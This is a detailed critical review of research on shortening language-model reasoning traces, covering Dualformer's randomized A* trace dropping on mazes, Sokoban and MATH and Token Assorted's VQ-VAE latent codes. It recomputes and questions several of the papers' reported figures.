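|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | Five create and four close clauses | 45 |
| 1 | All close clauses | Five create clauses | 25 |
| 2 | The cost tokens as well | create 0 2, create 0 1, create 0 0, create 1 1, create 1 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 percent of the create clauses as well | Usually three or four of those five | About 10 |
| 4 | The whole trace | Nothing | 0 |

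Level 1 keeps every square A* discovered in the log but removes the record of which one A* explored next. Level 2 also removes the sums A* uses to choose that square, so the model must compute them internally or do without them.

The Level 3 deletions ignore whether a square is on the path. In this log, four of the five squares are on it (all but (1,1)), so a random deletion will usually remove part of the path. A model trained on such logs may write a trace that doesn't contain the whole path, so it has to learn to fill in the missing squares when it writes the plan.

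The method resembles the fill-in training that Nolte and colleagues used on mazes, but Dualformer predicts the next token of whatever is left and never has to restore the missing tokens.

### Choosing a level during training

The training program doesn't prepare shortened logs in advance. Each time an example comes up, it draws a level at random with these probabilities:

| Task | Complete | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
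|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 0.45 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.05 |
| Sokoban | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Su and colleagues tried three sets of probabilities and, for each task, kept the one with the lowest error on held-out examples. The set they chose for neither task left 80 percent of the logs complete and gave each level of dropping a 5 percent probability.

Each maze appears about 64 times in training. On average, it appears with its complete log 29 times, with the Level 1, 2 and 3 versions about 11 times each, and with only the plan three times. The Level 3 versions also differ from one another, because the program picks a new set of clauses to delete each time.

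Shorter logs make training a little cheaper. For 30-by-30 mazes, it took 30 hours on eight GPUs, against 36 hours with complete logs.

### One token selects the mode

Every trace starts with the token *create*, whatever its level, and every response without a trace starts with *plan*. A user can therefore put Dualformer in fast mode by adding *plan* after the prompt and the usual start token, or in slow mode by adding *create* there instead. In auto mode, the user adds neither and the model generates this token itself.

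Su and colleagues show this on a 15-by-15 maze with the start at (9,10) and the goal at (3,6). After *plan*, the model writes a 16-step path and stops. After *create*, it writes 47 create clauses and then the same path. This trace includes costs but no close clauses, so it follows the Level 1 format. The square (5,13) appears twice, first with a cost of 9 and later with a cost of 7, as expected when A* finds a shorter route to a square it has already reached.

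The complete logs and Levels 1 to 3 all start with the word *create*, so how detailed the trace will be depends on what the model writes after it.

### Results in the three modes

The table shows the share of 1,000 new tasks for which at least one of 64 responses was optimal. The average trace length, in tokens, is in brackets. An asterisk marks a score that can't be right as printed.

| Task | Solution-only | Fast | Complete-trace | Slow | Auto |
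|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 72.0% | 91.8% | 94.6% (495) | 99.6% (278) | 99.7% (222) |
| 20 × 20 | 56.3% | 90.9% | 98.3% (851) | 98.9% (439) | 99.5% (351) |
| 25 × 25 | 39.7% | 83.9% | 95.2% (1,208) | 99.9%* (589) | 98.6% (427) |
| 30 × 30 | 30.0% | 80.0% | 93.3% (1,538) | 97.6% (854) | 96.6% (617) |
| Sokoban | 86.8% | 97.3%* | 92.9% (3,600) | 94.5% (1,482) | 94.0% (494) |

On the largest mazes, fast mode scores 80.0 percent on the best-of-64 measure, compared with 30.0 percent for a solution-only model of the same size. Neither writes a trace. Fast mode's lead grows from 20 points on the smallest mazes to 50 on the largest. Best-of-64 is a lenient measure, but fast mode also leads on a stricter one: it found at least three optimal plans for 66.0 percent of the largest mazes, compared with 26.0 percent for the solution-only model.

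Fast mode also finds an average of 18 different correct plans per 30-by-30 maze, against fewer than two. Su and colleagues take this as a sign that Dualformer has learned how mazes work.

Slow mode beats the complete-trace model by 4.3 points on the largest mazes with traces 44 percent shorter. Auto mode gives up one of those points and cuts the length by 60 percent. In Sokoban, the gains in accuracy are only 16 and 11 puzzles out of 1,000, but the traces shrink by 59 percent in slow mode and 86 percent in auto mode. (Slow mode also writes less than half as much as the best bootstrapped model, though it less often finds three optimal plans in 64 tries.)

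Su and colleagues describe the savings as fewer reasoning steps, but they counted tokens, and much of the saving could come from shorter notation. In the small maze, a Level 2 trace lists the same squares as the complete trace in a third as many tokens. They don't report the number of distinct squares in each trace, which would show how much less Dualformer searches.

They also gave one 30-by-30 maze to o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models from 2024, and both drew paths through walls. One maze is weak evidence, and newer models have long since replaced these two.

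### Scores that cannot be right

The optimal and solved percentages printed for fast mode in Sokoban were probably swapped. They are 97.3 percent optimal and 94.8 percent solved, but every optimal plan also solves its task, so the optimal share can't be larger. The stricter three-of-64 scores have the same problem, at 94.4 and 90.0 percent. Swapping the first pair back gives 94.8 percent optimal and 97.3 percent solved, which is very close to slow and auto mode.

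The 25-by-25 result for slow mode is given as 99.9 percent optimal and 99.7 percent solved. The discrepancy is two mazes, so it hardly affects the comparison. Both errors remain in the version that Su and colleagues published at ICLR.

The score meant to grade every response has a less obvious problem. A response scores zero if its plan fails, and otherwise scores the optimal cost divided by the plan's cost. These values are then averaged over all 64 responses. For fast mode on the largest mazes, the printed average is 0.906. But in 14.3 percent of those mazes, fewer than three of the 64 plans worked. Those mazes add almost nothing to the average, so the true score can't be above about 0.86. The printed values look more like scores for the best plan in each batch, and they don't support Su and colleagues' conclusion that the individual plans are of high quality.

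The complete-trace model's row for 30-by-30 mazes also looks like a copying mistake. Its score on this measure (0.964) and its number of different correct plans (7.60) exactly match the 15-by-15 row, while the two sizes in between have 14.53 and 18.85 plans. This matters because Su and colleagues cite the 7.6 when they introduce the method, as evidence that Searchformer's samples are too alike.

Some figures in the text don't match the tables either. According to the tables, slow mode's traces on the largest mazes are 44.5 percent shorter, not 45.5. Fast mode's optimal rate on those mazes is 2.7 times that of the solution-only model, not 2.8, and its three-of-64 rate is 2.5 times as high, not 2.97.

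### When auto mode writes a trace

To test whether auto mode adapts to difficulty, Su and colleagues sampled 64 responses for each of 1,000 new mazes with wall densities between 0.3 and 0.5. They measured the share of working paths that came after a trace. This share rose with wall density and maze size.

They offer two reasons: hard mazes may need a trace, or the model may choose more often to write one. The count can't distinguish between these because it excludes failed paths. If fast answers fail more often in dense mazes, slow answers will make up a larger share of the remaining paths, even if the model opens with *create* just as often as in sparser mazes.

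The average trace lengths give a rough estimate of how often the model skips the trace in auto mode. An auto-mode response that opens with *create* is the same as a slow-mode one, so the lower average in auto mode must come from responses with no trace, assuming that these count as zero tokens. On the largest mazes, the average drops from 854 tokens in slow mode to 617 in auto mode, so roughly 28 percent of responses skipped the trace. The same calculation gives 20 percent for the smallest mazes and 67 percent for Sokoban. This method gives more weight to mazes with long traces. By this estimate, the model skips the trace more often in large mazes than in small ones, which is the opposite of what the count of working paths suggests.

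Only 5 percent of the training examples had no trace, so these shares are surprisingly high. The loss function is a likely cause. Lehnert and colleagues divided each example's loss by its length. If Su and colleagues kept that rule, the first token of a bare 40-token Sokoban plan counted about 90 times as much in training as the first token of a response with a 3,600-token log. The model would then minimize its loss by opening with *plan* much more than 5 percent of the time. With typical lengths, the formula predicts about 30 percent for the largest mazes and 75 percent for Sokoban, fairly close to the estimates above.

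If this is right, auto mode mostly reflects the relative lengths of plans and logs and responds to difficulty only indirectly. The effect of wall density would also fit, because denser walls make paths longer and leave fewer open squares to log, and both changes would make *create* a more likely opening.

### Which parts of the recipe matter

The obvious simpler recipe is to mix complete logs with bare plans and skip the partial levels. Su and colleagues trained models on such mixtures with different shares of bare plans. These are the results for 30-by-30 mazes:

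| Share of bare plans | Slow: optimal | Slow: trace length | Fast: optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (complete-trace) | 93.3% | 1,538 | – |
| 5% | 96.3% | 2,022 | 66.3% |
| 10% | 97.7% | 1,720 | 76.9% |
| 20% | 95.0% | 1,851 | 55.4% |
| 40% | 64.3% | 1,854 | 43.4% |
| 50% | 58.0% | 1,652 | 43.0% |
| 60% | 43.0% | 1,983 | 39.2% |
| 80% | 47.8% | 1,648 | 38.0% |
| 100% (solution-only) | – | – | 30.0% |
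| Dualformer | 97.6% | 854 | 80.0% |

Most mixtures do worse than Dualformer, some much worse. But the one with 10 percent bare plans comes within about three points of it in fast mode and matches it in slow mode. So training one model on both complete logs and a few bare plans is enough to produce most of the jump from 30 to 80 percent in fast mode, without any partly deleted logs. Adding partly deleted logs clearly shortens the output in slow mode, where the 10 percent mixture needs twice as many tokens as Dualformer.

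Su and colleagues' tables contradict their claim that Dualformer beats every mixture on all five tasks in both modes. The mixture leads by a single maze in the case above and by more in Sokoban, where the mixture with 60 percent bare plans scores 98.0 percent in fast mode, against 97.3 percent reported for Dualformer. Dualformer's correct score is probably 94.8 percent, which would widen the gap. However, the mixtures' fast-mode scores in Sokoban are all whole percentages, which suggests they were tested on 100 puzzles instead of 1,000.

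The collapse of slow mode at 40 percent and above is odd, because the model still writes a full-length log before its plan. Memorization may again be the cause. With 10 percent bare plans, slow mode finds 27 different correct plans per maze, but with 60 percent it finds only three, not many more than the solution-only model. Dividing each example's loss by its length would make this worse, because at a 40 percent share the bare examples would account for more than 90 percent of the training weight on plan tokens. The model would then learn to write plans almost entirely from examples without a log.

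In a second set of experiments, Su and colleagues added the levels one at a time. They tested the variants without Level 4 only in slow mode, because those variants were never trained on a bare plan. The table gives average trace lengths in tokens.

| Levels in training | 15 × 15 | 20 × 20 | 25 × 25 | 30 × 30 | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 495 | 851 | 1,208 | 1,538 | 3,600 |
| 1 | 396 | 563 | 735 | 1,183 | 3,000 |
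| 1 and 2 | 324 | 549 | 750 | 966 | 2,272 |
| 1 to 3 | 287 | 542 | 594 | 759 | 1,638 |
| 1 to 4 (Dualformer) | 278 | 439 | 589 | 854 | 1,482 |

The traces generally get shorter as the levels add up, with two exceptions, at 25 by 25 when Level 2 joins and at 30 by 30 when Level 4 does. Accuracy barely moves. On the largest mazes, the four variants score 97.5, 98.1, 96.8 and 97.6 percent, all above the complete-trace model's 93.3. Deleting the close clauses from half the logs is therefore enough for the whole gain in accuracy, and the harsher levels mainly save tokens. (One more impossible entry turns up here. In 20-by-20 mazes, the variant with Levels 1 to 3 supposedly found three optimal plans more often than it found one, at 99.9 and 99.5 percent.)

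In Sokoban, the traces shrink much more than the training logs did. Dualformer's training kept 70 percent of the Sokoban logs complete, so the average non-empty log had more than 80 percent of its original length. Yet slow-mode traces are only 41 percent as long as those of the complete-trace model. The loss function would again favour shorter versions, but a rough calculation suggests that this would reduce the length only to about 70 percent. The rest may be a real reduction in searching, though nobody has shown this.

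### Mazes unlike the training mazes

All these tests used mazes of the same size and wall density as the training mazes. Su and colleagues also took a model trained on 20-by-20 mazes with wall densities from 0.3 to 0.5 and tested its slow mode at other densities.

| Wall density | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0% | 0% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Solved | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 72% |

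At a wall density of 0.6, the model solves about two thirds of the mazes. At 0.1 and 0.2, it solves none, even with 64 attempts at each maze. These mazes should be easier because they have fewer walls, and A* can solve them without any changes. So Dualformer did not learn a general version of A* from the logs.

Su and colleagues suspect that the model failed on every 20-by-20 maze at density 0.2 because the prompt listed fewer walls and was therefore too short. Another of their tests makes that doubtful, since the same model solved every 20-by-10 maze. If those mazes had the usual densities and the same prompt format, they had 60 to 100 wall squares, while a 20-by-20 maze at density 0.2 has about 80, so the prompts would have been about equally long. The problem may instead be in the search itself, because with few walls many more squares tie on cost plus estimate, and the model wasn't trained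 on logs like that.

On the other rectangular mazes, the optimal rate was 94 percent or higher at widths of 12, 14, 18 and 19, but it dropped to 73 percent at 16 for no obvious reason.

Su and colleagues say they used 50 mazes for each density. Every score should then be a multiple of 2 percent, so 97 percent is impossible. The scores of 73 and 99 percent for rectangular mazes are also impossible if those tests were the same size. They may have used 100 mazes, which would barely change what the zero scores mean.

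### Dropping steps from written mathematics

Written math solutions have no close clauses or cost tokens, so the four levels don't apply to them. Su and colleagues instead deleted each intermediate step with a fixed probability, again making new random choices each time an example came up.

The researchers started from MATH, a collection of competition problems with 7,500 training and 5,000 test questions. Its solutions are terse, so they had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's larger language models, write four more detailed versions of each training solution. This produced 30,000 solutions, typically with six to ten steps. They then fine-tuned two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, for two passes through the data.

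In each group below, the first score is for a single answer generated by greedy decoding, and the second is the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 20 samples. The length is for the greedy answer.

| Steps dropped | Mistral: single | Mistral: 20 samples | Mistral: tokens | Llama: single | Llama: 20 samples | Llama: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.9% | 59.6% | 527 | 19.7% | 62.7% | 548 |
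| 10% | 18.6% | 61.6% | 508 | 20.1% | 63.4% | 544 |
| 20% | 17.8% | 61.4% | 477 | 20.5% | 63.9% | 525 |
| 30% | 17.8% | 61.9% | 497 | 20.5% | 63.4% | 515 |
| 40% | 17.0% | 56.4% | 434 | 20.4% | 63.4% | 490 |

When Su and colleagues dropped 10 percent of the steps, Mistral-7B's single-answer score rose from 16.9 to 18.6 percent, a gain of 85 questions. That is probably more than chance, since the sampling error on each score is about half a point. Llama-3-8B gained at most 0.8 points, or 40 questions, which could easily be noise. When they dropped 40 percent of the steps, Mistral-7B's 20-sample score fell from 59.6 to 56.4 percent, while Llama-3-8B showed no such loss.

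The reductions in length are modest compared with those in the mazes. With 40 percent of the steps missing from the training data, the answers are only 18 percent shorter for Mistral-7B and 11 percent shorter for Llama-3-8B. An example from the paper suggests this is because the model combines steps and still does nearly all the arithmetic. For a question about the price of juice, the ordinary Llama model writes five steps and the one trained with 40 percent dropping writes three, but it moves the price per ounce into its first step.

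Rewriting the solutions had a larger effect than dropping steps. Mistral-7B scored 13.1 percent after fine-tuning on the original MATH solutions, with answers of 290 tokens. Fine-tuning on the rewritten solutions raised the score by 3.8 points and lengthened the answers to 527 tokens. Dropping steps then raised the score by up to another 1.7 points. There were also four times as many rewritten solutions as originals, so the extra detail may not explain all of the 3.8-point gain.

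Some of the rewritten solutions also contain errors. The rewriting prompt included the final answer, so the larger model could give the correct answer even when its steps were wrong. Su and colleagues print four versions of a solution to a problem about a geometric sequence whose common ratio is 2/3. One version derives a ratio of 4/9, makes further mistakes, and still ends with the correct answer, 144. Their method trains on flawed solutions like this one in the same way as on correct ones.

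Fast mode also works differently here, because the models get almost no training on bare answers. A solution with six or more steps almost never loses all of them when each has a 10 percent chance of being deleted. Su and colleagues therefore force a bare answer by ending the prompt with "The answer is:". With 10 percent dropping, Mistral-7B's score in this mode rises from 9.6 to 11.3 percent, and Llama-3-8B's from 13.1 to 13.3 percent. Practice at skipping a step may help a little with skipping all of them, but both models still score much higher when they write the steps out.

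### Switchable reasoning in released models

Many released language models now let users turn reasoning on or off. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team fine-tuned a model on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, keeping an empty thinking block in the examples without it. A developer can then switch reasoning off by placing that empty block at the start of the response, much as the word *plan* does for Dualformer. This method is closer to the mixtures of complete logs and bare plans than to trace dropping, though the Qwen team found that the model could also answer from reasoning cut off partway, without any training for it. None of this shows that the team took the idea from Dualformer. Qwen3's switch also separates the two modes less completely than Dualformer's, whose plans have no room for stray reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025),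 Qwen3-8B scored 63 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with an average of 11,394 tokens, and 24 percent with reasoning off, when it still wrote 4,062 tokens. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports similar leaks of reasoning in released models. The feature has still become common, and 13 of the 21 open models in *S1Arena-MM* (2026), which tests models that handle images and sound as well as text, have an official thinking mode. Turning reasoning off can greatly lower a model's success rate. In *Sanzaru* (2026), where teams of models defuse a simulated bomb, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded 20.4 percent of the time without reasoning, 30.6 percent with at most 4,096 tokens of it, and 59.7 percent with no limit.

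## Replacing the opening of a trace with discrete codes

Trace dropping shortened written mathematical reasoning only a little. In *Token Assorted*, Su and colleagues instead compressed the opening of each training trace, using a separate network that turns each group of 16 text tokens into one latent code.

### The compressor

The separate network is a vector-quantized variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE. An autoencoder has an encoder that turns the input into something smaller and a decoder that tries to rebuild the input from it. van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), then at DeepMind, introduced the vector-quantized version in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, where the encoder has to choose from a fixed list of codes. They used it on images, video and speech. Their speech model compressed recordings by a factor of 64, and the rebuilt recordings had the same words with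 a different intonation. Su and colleagues wanted something similar for reasoning, with codes that preserve the steps but not the phrasing.

Their VQ-VAE handles each chunk of 16 tokens in three steps:

1. The encoder, a transformer with only two layers, turns the chunk into one vector (a list of numbers).
2. A lookup finds the nearest vector in the codebook, a learned list. The position of that entry in the list is the latent code.
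3. The decoder, also with two layers, rebuilds the 16 tokens from the codebook entry and a second vector that summarizes the prompt.

The nearest codebook entry is the one with the smallest squared distance to the encoder's output. If a codebook has the entries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoder produces (0.8, 0.1), the squared distances are 0.65, 0.05 and 1.45. The lookup therefore picks the second entry, and the decoder receives (1, 0).

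The appendix to *Token Assorted* gives codebook sizes of 64 entries for logic problems, 512 for mazes and 1,024 for mathematics, though the main text gives 1,024 for all three. Even 1,024 codes are far fewer than the possible 16-token sequences, and far too few to cover the names and numbers in every question. The decoder therefore also needs the prompt, which can supply those details, so the same code can stand for different text in different problems.

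### The three loss terms

The VQ-VAE learns by minimizing a loss with three terms:

L(X) = −log p(X | q(X̄), g(P)) + Σ ‖sg[x̄ᵢ] − q(x̄ᵢ)‖² + β · Σ ‖x̄ᵢ − sg[q(x̄ᵢ)]‖²

Here X is the text, x̄ᵢ is the encoder's vector for chunk i, X̄ is all of those vectors together, q is the lookup, and g(P) is the vector for the prompt. The symbol sg, short for "stop gradient", means that training treats whatever is inside the brackets as a fixed number and adjusts only the other part.

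The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the same −log *p* penalty as in next-token training, applied to the text that the decoder rebuilds. It trains both the decoder and the encoder. The lookup makes it hard to train the encoder, because a tiny change in the encoder's vector usually leaves the nearest entry the same and so doesn't affect the output. The training program therefore calculates how the decoder's input should change and applies that correction directly to the encoder's output, as if there were no lookup.

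Because this shortcut skips the codebook, the second term trains it by pulling the chosen entry toward the encoder's vector. The third term, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's vector toward the entry, with a strength set by β. Without this loss, the encoder's vectors could keep growing while the codebook lagged behind. In the small example, both squared distances are 0.05. The second term moves the entry (1, 0) toward (0.8, 0.1), and the third moves the encoder's output toward (1, 0). Van den Oord and colleagues used a β of 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 gave similar results. Later systems, such as the one in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026), still use these last two terms.

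Su and colleagues print the first term without its minus sign, as van den Oord and colleagues did in 2017. Minimizing the loss as printed would train the decoder to give the real text a low probability. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Image Models with Auxiliary Decoders* (2019) includes the minus sign, and the omission is almost certainly a misprint.

Su and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE for each benchmark, for 100,000 steps of 32 examples each. The training text included the prompt, the trace and the solution, but they later encoded only the trace.

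### Mixing codes and words

In the second stage, Su and colleagues rewrite the language model's training examples. They replace the first *m* tokens of a trace with *m*/16 codes, put a marker before and after the codes, and leave the remaining text and the solution unchanged. With *m* = 32, a trace of 100 tokens becomes two codes, two markers and 68 tokens of text, for a total of 72 tokens.

The language model receives only each code's index, not its vector in the codebook, so it has to learn how to use each new code from the surrounding prompts and text. This is hard to do in a short fine-tuning run, when the model learned its other tokens from trillions of words. Su and colleagues therefore varied *m* at random, so that the model trained on the same kinds of problems with many different mixtures of codes and text.

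For each example, Token Assorted first draws a maximum from the list 0, 72, 128, 160, 192, 224 and 256, then draws *m* from the multiples of 16 between zero and that maximum, inclusive. (The paper describes the whole list as multiples of 16, but 72 isn't one, so draws under that maximum presumably stop at 64.) If all seven maximums are equally likely, about 23 percent of the examples keep their full written trace, and the others open with one to 16 codes. The cap of 256 may come from the VQ-VAE, which handles at most 256 tokens in the mathematics experiments.

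*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, in which the model feeds its last hidden state, a continuous vector, back in as the next input, without using a codebook. Hao and colleagues train the model in stages, removing one more written step each time, while Su and colleagues mix all amounts of replacement in a single training run.

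In one of the printed answers, the fine-tuned model computes the binomial coefficient "15 choose 2", the number of ways to pick two items from 15. It opens with codes 888, 744, 196, 92 and 557. It then continues in ordinary notation with 15!/(2!(15 − 2)!), reduces this to 15 × 14 / 2, and gives the correct answer, 105. At 16 tokens per code, the five codes stand for about 80 tokens of text. The model produced the codes itself, so there is no original text to compare them with.

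The readable text in this answer contains the whole calculation, as it does in the other five answers that Su and colleagues print. In one of them, the readable text begins partway through a restatement of the question. In these examples, at least, the codes seem to have replaced the introduction but little of the mathematics.

### Logic problems

Su and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, OpenAI's small language model from 2019, on two sets of artificial logic problems, ProntoQA and ProsQA. The problems consist of statements about invented categories, such as "every yumpus is a rempus", and the model has to follow a chain of them to a conclusion. Each ProntoQA problem has exactly one correct proof, while ProsQA requires the model to plan ahead because its problems have many misleading branches.

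The mixed traces raised accuracy on ProntoQA from 98.8 to 100 percent and cut the average output from 92.5 tokens to 7.7. On ProsQA, accuracy rose from 77.5 to 96.2 percent, and the output fell from 49.4 tokens to 10.9. (In the text, Su and colleagues give the ProsQA gain as 17.5 points, but the table shows 18.7.)

The traces almost disappear because they are short to begin with. A solution-only model writes 8.2 tokens on ProsQA, so the trace is about 41 tokens, well under the cap of 256. At 16 tokens per code, the trace becomes 2.6 codes, and adding the answer gives 10.8 tokens, almost exactly the reported length. The same calculation for ProntoQA gives 8.6 tokens, slightly more than the reported 7.7. So the model evidently writes nearly the entire trace in codes.

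Hao and colleagues' results on the same problems make me doubt that the codes carry the reasoning, although these scores look like strong evidence that they do. The group tested several methods that leave nothing informative in place of the trace. One is iCoT, by Deng and colleagues, which gradually deletes the trace during training until only the answer remains. Another replaces Coconut's continuous vectors with pause tokens, which are identical and have no content.

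| Method | ProntoQA | Tokens | ProsQA | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution-only | 93.8% | 3.0 | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| Complete written trace | 98.8% | 92.5 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Latent codes (*Token Assorted*) | 100% | 7.7 | 96.2% | 10.9 |
| Coconut | 99.8% | 9.0 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Coconut's stages with pause tokens | 100.0% | 3.0 | 96.6% | 8.2 |
| Coconut's stages with nothing added | 99.9% | 3.0 | 95.5% | 8.2 |
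| iCoT | 99.8% | 3.0 | 98.2% | 8.2 |

The last three methods do about as well as the codes, and iCoT scores two points higher on ProsQA with no trace. Su and colleagues compare their method with iCoT and pause tokens in mathematics but leave both out of the logic results.

The written trace seems to be the problem on ProsQA. It adds less than a point to the solution-only score, and Hao and colleagues found that a model reasoning in words often commits to a wrong branch and then invents a link to get out of it. Any training method that gradually removes the written trace may therefore help, whatever replaces it.

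The comparison with the written trace isn't quite fair either. The scores and token counts in the first two rows are identical in both papers, so Su and colleagues apparently reused Hao and colleagues' figures. Hao and colleagues trained for 50 passes through the data, while Su and colleagues trained for 16,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 115 passes through ProsQA's 17,886 problems and 230 through ProntoQA's 9,000.

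### The Keys-Finding Maze

The third artificial task is a maze of connected rooms with red, green and blue doors. Each door needs the key of its own color, and the agent can hold only one key at a time. In Su and colleagues' 19-by-19 example, the red key is a distraction, and the agent has to fetch the blue key, open the blue door, fetch the green key and walk most of the way back, which takes 50 moves.

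They trained a small transformer from scratch on 100,000 of these mazes and sampled ten answers to each test maze. A maze counts as solved if at least one answer is a legal route to the goal, even if it isn't the shortest. The solution-only model solved 3 percent, the model with complete traces 43 percent, and the model with codes 62.8 percent. The codes therefore added 19.8 points over complete traces, though the paper's text says 15. Su and colleagues describe a test set of 300 mazes, but no whole number of mazes out of 300 gives 62.8 percent. The figure matches 314 out of 500, the size of their validation set.

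The lengths are harder to explain. The average output fell by 937 tokens, from 1,312 to 374.6, but replacing 256 tokens with 16 codes removes only 240. At 16 tokens per code, a reduction of 937 would require replacing about 1,000 tokens. The trace seems to contain fewer than that, since the solution-only model writes 645 tokens for the route alone. The model with codes writes fewer than 645 tokens in total, even though the method leaves the route in plain notation. Perhaps the solution-only model's routes are long because nearly all of them fail, or perhaps Su and colleagues encoded more of the response in this experiment than they describe.

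The traces also differ from the ones Searchformer learned from. Su and colleagues say that they come from A*, but the example they print lists 51 positions, all on the route to the goal. An A* log of this maze would also include many squares that didn't lead to the goal. If the example is typical, the trace is a preliminary version of the route with costs attached, and the benefit of encoding it is little evidence about compressing a search.

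Varied responses to the same maze may explain part of the gain. The maze models trained for 100,000 steps of 1,024 examples, so each maze came up about a thousand times. With complete traces, the response to a maze was the same every time, which makes it easy to memorize. If Su and colleagues redrew *m* each time a maze came up, the model with codes trained on up to 17 versions of the response. Random trace dropping in Dualformer provided the same kind of variety.

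### Mathematics in words

For mathematics, Su and colleagues fine-tuned three of Meta's Llama models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, in one pass through 395,000 examples. The questions come from MetaMathQA, a collection of reworded and reversed versions of problems from the benchmarks MATH and GSM8K (grade-school word problems). Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model, generated the solutions.

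Token Assorted tested the models with greedy decoding on MATH, GSM8K and five benchmarks that were not used to make the training data. The table shows the average score over all seven and the average answer length in tokens.

| Model | Solution-only | Complete written trace | Codes, then words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.6% | 14.1% (655) | 17.8% (518) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.7% | 25.2% (643) | 28.1% (514) |
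| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.6% | 33.4% (579) | 37.9% (514) |

The models with codes score 3 to 4.5 points higher and write 17 percent less on average. Across the three models and seven benchmarks, they score higher than models using the complete written trace in 19 of 21 comparisons, tie in one and score 0.2 points lower in the other. This is the best evidence for the method, and it would be hard to attribute to chance.

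The averages exaggerate the gains somewhat. One of the seven benchmarks has only 30 questions, taken from China's 2023 college entrance exam, the Gaokao, yet it counts as much as the 5,000 questions in MATH. Su and colleagues highlight in the abstract that the 8B model's Gaokao score rose from 16.7 to 30.0 percent, which is four more correct answers. Without the Gaokao questions, the model's average gain falls from 4.5 points to 3.0.

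For the 1B model, 1.6 of the 3.7 points gained come from one poor baseline result. With complete traces, the baseline scored 3.4 percent on DeepMind-Math, a set of school problems, while the solution-only model scored 10.4 percent. The baseline's answers were also much longer than those of the larger models. Something probably went wrong, such as answers running on without finishing. The gain also depends on the training data, and for the 8B model it nearly disappears with another collection, DART-MATH.

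Su and colleagues say in the text that the 8B model gains 5.3 points on average, but their table gives 4.5, which matches the individual scores. Some of the other printed averages are slightly off. Recalculated from the individual scores, the 1B model's average rises from 13.6 to 17.4 percent and the 3B model's from 25.8 to 28.7, so the gains are about the same as printed.

The 8B model scored higher on MATH with pause tokens (39.6 percent) than with codes (37.2 percent). But the model with pause tokens did far worse outside MATH and GSM8K, and averaged 25.9 percent.

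### How many tokens the codes should save

Written math answers shrink much less than the logic traces. These answers run to about 600 tokens, and the method can replace at most the first 256 with codes.

Su and colleagues don't say how much of the saving the codes should produce, but we can estimate it roughly from their settings. On average, *m* is half the maximum, or 32 when the maximum is 72. The average over the seven maximums is therefore (0 + 32 + 64 + 80 + 96 + 112 + 128)/7, or about 73 tokens. Since 16 tokens become one, the codes should save 15/16 of that, about 69 tokens per answer. The 8B model's answers went from 578.5 tokens to 513.7, a saving of 65. The 1B and 3B models saved about twice as much, so something other than the codes must also have shortened their answers.

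The close match for the 8B model looks like a coincidence when the tokens saved per answer are broken down by benchmark.

| Benchmark | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 82 | 205 | 10 |
| DeepMind-Math | 199 | 53 | 30 |
| College-Math | 118 | 78 | 34 |
| MATH | 145 | 133 | 52 |
| TheoremQA | 161 | 89 | 123 |
| OlympiadBench | 247 | 334 | 190 |
| Average | 137 | 129 | 65 |

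The models save 9 to 16 tokens on GSM8K, where answers average about 200 tokens. If they used codes as often as the training examples did, they would save 60 to 70 tokens there and on nearly every other benchmark. On the competition problems in OlympiadBench, two of the three models save more than the 240 tokens that 16 codes could save.

The six printed answers suggest that the models use few codes. They open with two, one, one, five, two and one codes, an average of two, which would save only about 28 tokens per answer after counting the markers. Six is a small sample, but the 8B model saved a similar number of tokens on several benchmarks.

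Greedy decoding may explain why the model stops writing codes early in mathematics but not in ProntoQA. In the training data, the closing marker follows the first code about 11 percent of the time. A greedy model stops writing codes as soon as the marker is more likely than any single code. In mathematics, there are so many possibilities for the next 16 tokens that perhaps no code reaches 11 percent. In ProntoQA, with one correct proof and only 64 codes, the next code is usually easy to predict, so the model keeps writing codes until the trace is finished.

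The rest of the saving would then come from the part in words. The models with codes save most where answers are longest, and a few answers that repeat themselves up to the length limit can raise the average length a lot. Having fewer of these would both shorten the average answer and raise accuracy. Su and colleagues don't report how many codes the models write or how many answers never finish, and either number would help determine where the saving comes from.

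(Their table of lengths has no usable figures for the solution-only models. It repeats their accuracy scores, so one model supposedly answers the Gaokao questions in 0.0 tokens.)

### Replacing everything, or replacing elsewhere

Su and colleagues also tried three other ways of putting codes into the training traces. The first replaces the whole trace with codes from the start of training. The second is a curriculum that replaces 16 more tokens, from left to right, in each of eight passes through the data. The third splits the trace into chunks of 16 tokens and replaces each chunk with probability one half. The scores are averages over the same seven benchmarks.

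| Training traces | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (solution-only) | 4.6% | 6.7% | 9.6% |
| All codes | 5.6% | 11.8% | 15.0% |
| Curriculum | 7.8% | 10.9% | 15.8% |
| Random chunks as codes | 15.1% | 20.5% | 36.3% |
| Opening as codes | 17.8% | 28.1% | 37.9% |
| All words | 14.1% | 25.2% | 33.4% |

A trace made entirely of codes is only a little better than no trace. Su and colleagues explain that a model needs some remaining text to connect the codes to the language it already knows, which helps it interpret them.

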